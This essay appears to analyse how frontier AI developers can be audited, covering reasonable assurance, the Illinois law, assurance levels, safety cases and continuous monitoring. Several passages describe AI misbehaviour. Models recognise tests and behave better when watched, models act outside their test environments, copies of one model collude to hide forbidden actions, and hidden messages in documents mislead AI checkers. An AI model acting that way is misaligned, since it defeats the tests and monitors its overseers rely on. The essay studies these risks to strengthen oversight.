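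On 3 December the task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and they agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
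| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which remains nonbinding. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it agreed to do. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may negotiate the scope of the audit before anyone has decided what the auditor should measure.

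### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time for the field to build the expertise the audits will need.

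The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out the duty in detail, and law firms' summaries of the signed Act agree with it on the main points. The amendment covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

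Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives a similar list in its summary of the Act.

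Nobody has yet had to decide what substantial compliance means. Suppose a developer keeps 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework. Most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance if the other two concern the format of its records, but keeping 95% of the commitments is little reassurance if one of the two is the test for biological weapons that should precede every release.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to MultiState, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so outsiders cannot sue under it. The auditor's files could therefore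 stay private longer than KPMG's did in the Silicon Valley Bank case, where investors obtained them through their own lawsuit.

### Does the law require reasonable assurance?

The amendment requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the signed Act in the same terms. The amendment doesn't define the phrase or mention reasonable assurance, so whether the law requires that level of assurance is open to interpretation.

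There is a good argument that it does. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is an established term in American accounting, and an auditor following those standards must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. Legislators also chose the word "audit" when they could have asked for a review, which provides only limited assurance.

An accountant who took on the work would have another reason to read it this way. The AICPA's standards for reports on subjects other than financial statements do not let accountants perform a mere review of a company's internal controls or its compliance with a law. An accountant can either carry out a list of agreed procedures and report the results without giving any assurance, or do a full examination, which gives reasonable assurance and is the only one of the two that looks much like an audit.

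The argument on the other side starts with the fact that the auditor need not be an accountant. The law requires competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and a specialist laboratory that meets this requirement may never have worked under accounting standards. Those standards were also written for financial statements, for which accountants have detailed rules on what counts as an error. By adding "and best practices", the legislators may have meant only that auditors should work carefully and follow professional custom. The law also requires "a description" of whether the developer complied, which is looser than an opinion given with a stated level of confidence.

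The first argument seems somewhat stronger, because courts often give a technical phrase its technical meaning. But a laboratory could reasonably take the second view and issue a report based on much less evidence. Until the state or a court settles the question, readers of an Illinois audit should look for an explicit statement of the auditor's level of assurance.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes requiring auditors to state their level of confidence, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that range from limited confidence at AAL-1 to very high confidence at AAL-4. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

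| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or selective information | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Deliberate deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
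| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, with work aimed at detecting deception | Collusion among several people | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception | Deception too minor to affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include the inner workings of models, records of how the company trained them and used its computers, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Because some of this is highly sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise information that the company cannot share directly.

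A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the levels. A developer's framework prohibits releasing a model that fails a test of whether it helps people make a biological weapon. The developer's new model fails the test in 80% of runs. Staff run the test ten times, which gives them an 89% chance of at least one pass, and report only a passing run.

An auditor at AAL-1 might read the company's summary of that one run and see nothing wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask for the original logs, interview the staff who ran the test, and find the failures. But if an employee had deleted the logs of the failed runs, the interviews and remaining logs might all support the false report.

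At AAL-3, the auditor might compare the logs with another department's records of computer use, which would show ten runs instead of one. This is segregation of duties again, and it fails in the same way if the other department alters its records to match the logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that could not be falsified even by employees working together.

Auditors would therefore be concerned with deliberate deception mainly at the top two levels, which nobody can yet deliver. Under auditing standards for company accounts, an audit can also miss deception that involves collusion, so AAL-4 would offer more assurance than a financial audit does. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the upper levels feasible and cost-effective, so the obstacles are financial as well as technical.

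The levels also don't keep findings from going out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic deep assessments, a new release or serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the rest continuously. By comparison, an Illinois audit could be almost a year out of date when the next one begins.

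Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, and so may gain from a growing market for audits. Their case for more auditing therefore needs careful examination, but they have less reason to exaggerate what present audits would miss, since they would be selling those audits.

### Following a framework and having a good one

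An auditor who reports on a developer's safety might claim that the developer followed its safety framework, or that the framework is adequate, meaning that a developer who follows it will keep the risk acceptably low. The first claim can be true even if the framework is inadequate.

Two hypothetical developers use the same test of dangerous capabilities. The first promises to add safeguards to any model that scores above 40%, but releases without safeguards a model that scores 45%. The second sets its limit at 80% and releases a model that scores 75%, also without safeguards. A compliance auditor would criticise the first developer and clear the second, although the second released the more dangerous model. If customers and officials look only at the audit result, developers have a reason to promise less.

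The COSO framework similarly treats the choice of objectives as outside internal control. This is less of a problem for financial reporting, because the accounting rules and the criteria for judging a company's controls both come from outside the company. It is more of a problem for frontier AI developers, which write many of their own rules.

The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. Under the amendment, a framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether the mitigations were adequate. The detailed assessment of internal controls gives an ambitious auditor some room to criticise a badly designed safeguard, though a cautious one could check only whether staff followed the rules.

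Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures rather than accept the company's. This would catch a developer whose limit was far laxer than everyone else's, but not an industry in which every limit was too lax. Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This may give auditors a common standard, but the companies they audit would set it.

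### Anthropic's change of policy

A developer can change a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

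Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The company now publishes safety goals in place of its old pledge, reports on its progress towards them, and issues regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review.

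Chris Painter, a contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He told Time magazine he worried that moving away from fixed thresholds might let danger increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that the new policy allows Anthropic to carry on when competitors are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause is most useful.

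Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing alone, but the same conduct could break the policy in January and comply with it in March, which is a difficulty for an auditor. A company cannot make false accounts compliant by changing its own policy. If Scott Sullivan had first changed WorldCom's policy on line costs, his entries would still have been false under the accounting rules.

The Illinois amendment lets a developer make such changes without anyone's approval, but the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. This at least prevents a developer from weakening its rules in secret, and it lets critics respond to the justification. An auditor could make the disclosure more useful by stating which version the audit covered and listing any commitments removed or relaxed since the last audit.

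### Doubts about evaluators' independence

The value of an audit also depends on whether the auditor is free to report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might then assess controls it helped a developer design, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but she describes the gap accurately.

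Illinois has gone further by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer also may not make payment depend on the result, a rule that McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also describes. The developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It is unclear whether a firm that earns consulting fees from a developer has a "financial interest" in it, a question that Rice and Weber's findings on non-audit fees suggest is important.

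Auditors' dependence on their clients may be a worse problem in AI because there are so few developers to audit. An audit firm that served all six signatories for equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if one left, and a firm with two such clients would lose half. Evaluators also need access that only the developer can give. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting access to the next model.

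To protect auditors from this pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also recommend new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

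The PCAOB's record is a reason to take that last proposal seriously. Its inspectors have found many deficient audits, even at firms with decades of experience and detailed standards to follow. New auditors of AI developers will have less experience and less detailed standards, and neither the Accord nor the Illinois amendment provides for anyone to inspect their work.

According to Desai, the AICPA now offers a joint service with AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI systems. The service combines an accountant's report on a technology company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Accountants and AI specialists could each supply expertise the other lacks, but the client would still be paying both.

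## Whether reasonable assurance suits adversarial and novel AI failures

Auditors of frontier developers are likely to consider reasonable assurance first, because accountants already know how to give it. The case against using it for AI safety rests on four premises:

- Adversaries adapt to controls. People who want to misuse a model probe its safeguards for gaps, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
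- Controls address risks that someone has identified, which leaves out new kinds of failure.
- Finance can tolerate the risk that remains because companies can correct most of their errors, but nobody can correct a catastrophe.
- Developers use AI systems to check other AI systems. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they are not independent checks.

If these premises hold, an auditor could follow every rule and honestly claim reasonable assurance, yet leave the public exposed to a risk that people would not knowingly accept.

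### Adversaries who learn from each attempt

Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker can learn from every refusal and adapt. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of attempts to get instructions for making a weapon. A single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt is independent. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also share it, and readers can then learn very little from the 99.9% figure.

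Accountants can reply that fraud is adversarial too, and that auditors already plan for it by making their tests hard to predict. Developers can also plan for attackers. If a developer closes any account after ten refused requests, the attacker in the example needs 100 accounts, and opening that many may attract attention.

This reply works well for a developer's own staff, who could deceive an auditor much as WorldCom's did, but less well for people who misuse its models. Only a few executives at a company can order a large false entry, and they risk prison. But a popular model has many millions of users, some of them anonymous and beyond the reach of the police.

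A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave about five times in 1,000 tests. The testers will report a rate of 0.5%, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in that wrong figure.

If the testers can tell which tests the model failed to recognise, they can look at those 100 alone and find the true rate of 5%. OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This is a sensible precaution, but the testers need a reliable sign of recognition. They have one when a model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but not when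 it recognises the test without writing that down.

### SOC 2 reports as a test

Computer security offers some evidence on how well reasonable assurance works against attackers. Companies that store or process other people's data often hire an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 ("System and Organization Controls") report on their controls. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which contains the criteria for these reports, builds on the COSO framework. In the more demanding type of report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance.

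A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally try to break into the company's systems. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and a rule that staff must install security updates within 30 days, and staff miss the deadline on ten servers. An auditor who checks 25 servers at random has about a 78% chance of finding no exceptions. The auditor would then report that the control worked, which is fair, because staff followed the rule on 99% of the servers. But an attacker can scan all 1,000 servers automatically and needs to find only one of the ten that staff missed.

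Attackers can also go around the controls. In 2022 someone stole backups of customers' password vaults from LastPass, a password manager that had SOC 2 reports. LastPass later said the attacker had used a flaw in unrelated media software to break into the home computer of one of the four engineers with access to the necessary keys, and had then recorded the engineer's master password. An auditor could have found the company's own servers in good order and still had little reason to examine that computer.

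One theft doesn't show that SOC 2 reports are worthless. The company's controls may have stopped many simpler attacks and forced this attacker to take a harder route. A proper test would compare how often attackers succeed at similar companies with and without reports. That comparison is difficult because companies usually share the reports only with customers under a confidentiality agreement. Companies that hold valuable data are also more likely both to buy a report and to attract attackers.

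A separate weakness is that these reports may be fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of producing fake ones. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reported that the accusations included inventing evidence of "board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". Delve has disputed parts of the account, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which advises customers to ask who performed an audit, what it covered and what has changed since. It also suggests that readers should be curious about a claim of zero incidents across dozens of organisations.

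Before the accusations, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned in February 2026 that auditors were often signing reports within days or weeks. It added that auditors' independence could be questioned if they accept unrealistic deadlines or take clients from a platform that promises favourable results. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, goes further and treats the affair as evidence that the chain of trust behind a report can be weak.

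In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects the same pressures in AI and compares proposed AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could take a package to a more compliant agency if one refused the top rating. The agencies' penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Assigning auditors at random would remove the incentive to please clients, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that some reformers hope will improve safety testing.

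The SOC 2 evidence therefore supports the first premise only in part. A company can have reasonable assurance about its security controls and still be successfully attacked, and nobody has shown how much that assurance lowers the odds. If the Delve allegations are true, auditors did not do the work, and a stricter standard would help only if someone enforced it.

### Failures nobody has listed

An organisation usually designs a control for a known risk. The furniture workshop uses a three-way match because suppliers are known to overcharge. A developer can similarly test for help with biological weapons or attempts to steal data, but it can't write a test for a failure that nobody has imagined.

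OpenAI's experience illustrates the problem. In July 2026, it described how it had paused internal use of a long-running model and then written new evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in practice, but it had written them only after the failures occurred.

The COSO framework requires managers to assess risks, watch for changes that could make their controls ineffective, and monitor whether the controls still work. This is a good answer to the criticism that it covers only familiar risks. A developer that follows the framework should treat each new model as a change and look for new dangers before relying on old controls. Developers' own frameworks already contain commitments of this kind. METR (2025) found that they commonly include a timetable for evaluations, for example during training,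 before deployment and afterwards.

Learning from failures can also make a technology safer. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains that aviation investigators try to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. He warns AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe before building a similar system. This method depends on small failures coming before large ones, and aviation learned from accidents that killed at most a few hundred people at a time.

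COSO's risk assessment requires managers to search for new risks, but it cannot ensure that they find them. Similarly, red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can reveal a flaw but cannot show that no others exist. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that red-teaming's limitations can undermine the validity of a developer's safety assessments. COSO itself acknowledges that there may be risks "which no one can confidently predict with precision".

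COSO distinguishes assurance of achieving an objective from assurance of knowing about progress towards it, which is useful here. A new kind of model failure begins inside the developer, so it isn't strictly one of the outside events COSO has in mind, but managers are no better able to predict it. A developer's controls, like an airline's safety controls, might give its board reasonable assurance of learning about dangerous behaviour in time to act, but not of avoiding a catastrophe.

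How useful that is depends on how quickly harm follows the first sign of trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is probably enough to stop a model that is slowly copying files, but it may be far too long if the model can do its damage in five minutes.

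Monitors may also miss an unfamiliar danger. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines call for monitoring that catches known types of misbehaviour. Both the tests and the monitoring could therefore miss a danger that nobody had imagined.

Developers can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, using a rule that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. If a company has logged 500 failures and ten of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance is about 10 in 500, or 2%. A board could track this figure over time. But a more capable model may fail in different ways from its predecessors, so the estimate is least reliable just after a major release.

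Some controls work without anyone predicting the failure. A model with no connection to the internet can't attack a hospital's computers, whatever causes it to try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. But in 2026 models from more than one developer acted outside the environments built to test them, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Isolation also becomes less useful once customers need the model to send emails or change files.

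### Errors that a company cannot restate

A company that publishes a false profit figure can publish a correction. The correction doesn't repay everyone who relied on the first figure, such as Wirecard's shareholders, but the company, its investors and the market can usually carry on. A developer can also correct many AI failures by withdrawing a faulty update, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model or undo an epidemic that a model helped cause. Most of the loss in such a case would fall on people outside the company, who had no say in how much risk to accept.

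The numbers used in other industries seem to make the contrast enormous:

| Setting | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The audit of the furniture retailer described earlier | 5% | The chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially false accounts |
| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 | A guideline for the chance of serious damage to one reactor's core in a year |
| Large airliners | About 1 in 1 billion | The highest acceptable chance, per hour of flight, that one type of failure causes a catastrophe |

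The nuclear guideline would allow core damage roughly once a century across the approximately 95 reactors in the United States. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer a catastrophe from any one type of failure about once every 33 years.

The 5% is the chance that an examiner reaches the wrong conclusion, while the other two figures are the chances of a physical accident, so comparing them does not show that nuclear regulators are 500 times as strict as auditors. Both kinds of number can apply to one reactor. Its risk of core damage might be 1 in 10,000 a year, and an inspector might have a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a reactor that is more dangerous than that.

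The examiner's error still matters a great deal when the accident would be catastrophic. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and an auditor agrees. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

That is about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about scientific estimates of very small risks. Lowering the developer's estimate to one in a billion would hardly change the total, but halving the chance that the argument is wrong would almost halve it.

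Defenders of reasonable assurance can point out that nuclear regulators use the phrase too. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor to operate only if there is "reasonable assurance" that it will not endanger public health and safety. Brundage and colleagues note that the term implies more confidence in nuclear power and aviation than elsewhere. Like American accounting regulators, the NRC has declined to translate it into a percentage. In a 2009 decision on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, it said that reasonable assurance did not mean 95% confidence, but depended on technical judgement and compliance with its regulations.

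The NRC's use of "reasonable assurance" for nuclear reactors is a strong objection to the claim that the standard is too weak for catastrophic risks. But the strength of the assurance depends on what regulators require before anyone may use the phrase, so an AI auditor can't match the nuclear standard just by using the same words. The NRC has detailed rules for designing reactors, inspectors stationed at the plants and decades of operating records. Auditors of frontier developers have little comparable, and an accounting firm is more likely to understand the phrase in its accounting sense.

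Nuclear operators also inspect one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends something similar for AI, because one company's accident can damage all its competitors. It reports that support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. It concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a copy of a model.

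### AI systems that check one another

Developers have more activity to check than people can read, so they give much of the work to AI. At OpenAI, software classifiers monitor models and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. Teams of the company's strongest models also attack its isolated training systems to look for weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

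If human reviewers share even 5% of their failures, adding another reviewer soon helps little. Copies of a single model are likely to share far more, because they learned from the same data and tend to misunderstand the same instructions. If a message hidden in a document misleads the model doing the work, it may also mislead the copy that reads the document to check that work.

Copies of the same AI model could also remove one of the main obstacles to collusion. An employee who asks colleagues to help him steal risks being reported by any of them. But if one copy of a model is willing to hide a forbidden action, the others probably are too, since they would make the decision in the same way, and they might not even need to communicate to collude.

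Developers can reduce the problem by using different models as checkers and by keeping people involved. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 200 are unsafe. A copy of the model catches 100 of them, and a second copy catches none of the rest because it misses the same kinds of action. A model from another developer then catches 70 more, but 30 unsafe actions still get through.

People will struggle to find those 30. If they review a random 1% of the million actions, they will on average see fewer than one of them. They would do better to review the cases where the checkers disagree, along with a smaller random sample to look for failures that every checker misses. Under OpenAI's guidelines for training data, AI agents repair faulty material and people also review it.

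Even models from different developers are only partly independent, because they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of tests, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study measured errors in answering questions and screening job applications, so the rate may differ for models that monitor dangerous behaviour. Still, it suggests that developers should measure how often their checkers make the same mistakes before counting them as separate safeguards.

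### Safety cases

A safety case could address some of these problems by making the developer argue that its controls are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

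The argument begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Its case could depend on three further claims:

- The model cannot reach the live internet.
- If it does reach the internet, the monitoring system will detect this within 30 minutes.
- Staff will then stop the run before the model can do serious harm.

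A critic can challenge any of these claims. Results from attempts to break out of the isolated environment may support the first, and timed drills may support the second. If nobody has evidence about how much harm a model could do in 30 minutes, the third is plainly weak. An auditor who asked only whether the three controls existed and operated might miss this weakness.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. In November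 the company said it had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

Several of the proposed procedures address limits that COSO recognises. Another member of the team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it, which should help against faulty judgement. Staff must store records of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them, which makes override and collusion harder. Bu reports that the senior reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can stop the run. The reviewers could still all make the same mistake, as Citibank's three did.

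All these reviewers work for the company and may want the run to continue. The proposal would give auditors enough access to check whether the safety case is valid, and would open the safety case to internal oversight bodies. It covers only reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the risks of using the finished model inside or outside the company.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted to extend veto power to the board and technical staff. He also worried about relying on a list of risks. This last criticism is the same as the second premise. A safety case shows which dangers its authors considered, but readers can point out a missing danger only if they have thought of it themselves.

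Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying was already safe. Frontier developers face the same temptation to assume safety when they have spent months preparing a training run and the safety case is the last obstacle to starting it.

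### Numerical risk thresholds

A safety case also needs a standard for acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", which it takes to mean that they pose no unacceptable risk. If the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, it can make its case easier to prove by choosing a lenient limit.

A regulator could set a numerical limit instead, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes more than 50 deaths. People could then argue openly about the level of risk, and the limit would apply equally to every developer. But the regulator would need to justify the number. Kasirzadeh criticises developers' frameworks for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification, using an early version of Anthropic's framework as the main example.

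Nobody can verify such a low failure rate by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. The trials must also resemble real use, and an adversary or a model that recognises tests will prevent that.

Aircraft engineers face the same problem, since proving a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would require more than 340,000 years of flying. They instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual components. If each of two independent components has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. An AI developer can't simply multiply the failure rates of its safeguards in this way, because an attack that defeats one may also defeat the next.

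Developers therefore mostly base their present limits on capability, such as a score on a test, rather than on risk. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan for common capability limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the plan doesn't specify the exact threshold or what counts as passing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, and that body might settle such questions.

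A numerical estimate of catastrophic risk can still be useful if the developer states how uncertain it is. An estimate of one in a million should lead to different decisions if the plausible range extends up to one in 100 than if it extends only to one in 100,000. If the developer omits the range, readers could mistake a guess for a measurement because the figure looks precise.

### Continuous auditing

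An annual audit's findings soon go out of date, partly because a model's risks can change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues explain that the developer may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or change the instructions sent with each request. An auditor can also be right about a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only employees use.

In continuous auditing, software would run daily checks and alert the auditor to changes. It might compare the model customers are using with the version the auditor tested, or confirm that the monitoring system was on during every training run.

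OpenAI's own monitoring uses an estimated 20% on top of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. Management does this monitoring, so it counts as one of the company's controls. It becomes an audit only if someone independent can see the alerts, check how staff handled them and report the results.

A monitoring system can also produce more alerts than people can examine. Suppose it watches 10 million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff who see more than 100 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, and many ordinary controls break down in this way.

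Continuous auditing is a good remedy for stale findings but only a partial one for attackers and unforeseen failures, because checking for the wrong thing more often doesn't help.

### What reasonable assurance can still cover

The four premises are strongest against claims about outcomes, such as "this model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe", and much weaker against claims about process, such as "staff ran the required tests before each of the last 12 releases". The process claim concerns past events that left records, so an auditor can examine all 12 releases and look for signs of forgery, which auditors know how to do.

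| A developer's claim | Evidence | Suitable form of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran every required test before release | Test logs, records of computer use, interviews | An auditor's reasonable assurance |
| Monitoring covered every training run this year | Continuous system records | An auditor's reasonable assurance, updated during the year |
| The tests would reveal a dangerous capability | Experiments and expert argument | A safety case that outside experts can challenge |
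| The chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million a year | No direct test is feasible | An estimate with its range of uncertainty |

Aviation already gives process this role. Engineers can't test software long enough to prove that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and two computers running the same program will share its bugs. Regulators therefore accept an industry standard for developing and checking software instead of relying on a failure rate. The standard gets more demanding as the consequences of failure get worse. The current version has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

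The comparison with aircraft software has limits. Engineers can specify in advance what that software must do, and decades of experience show that the industry's process usually produces safe programs. Nobody has comparable evidence that a developer who follows its safety framework will produce a safe model. An auditor can say with reasonable assurance that the developer followed the framework, but should not let readers infer that the model is safe.

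Process claims also support the other methods. The three-part safety case described earlier depends on the monitoring system being switched on. If an auditor finds that it was off during two of 20 training runs, the case fails for those two runs, however good the argument was. Without such checks, outside experts could spend months debating a safety case whose factual claims were false.

An auditor reporting on process could state which claims the report covers and that it includes no opinion on the chance of a catastrophe. The auditor could also describe the limitations more specifically than the standard paragraph in a company's control report does, for example by naming the attacks that nobody tested and the AI checkers that used the same model as the system they checked.
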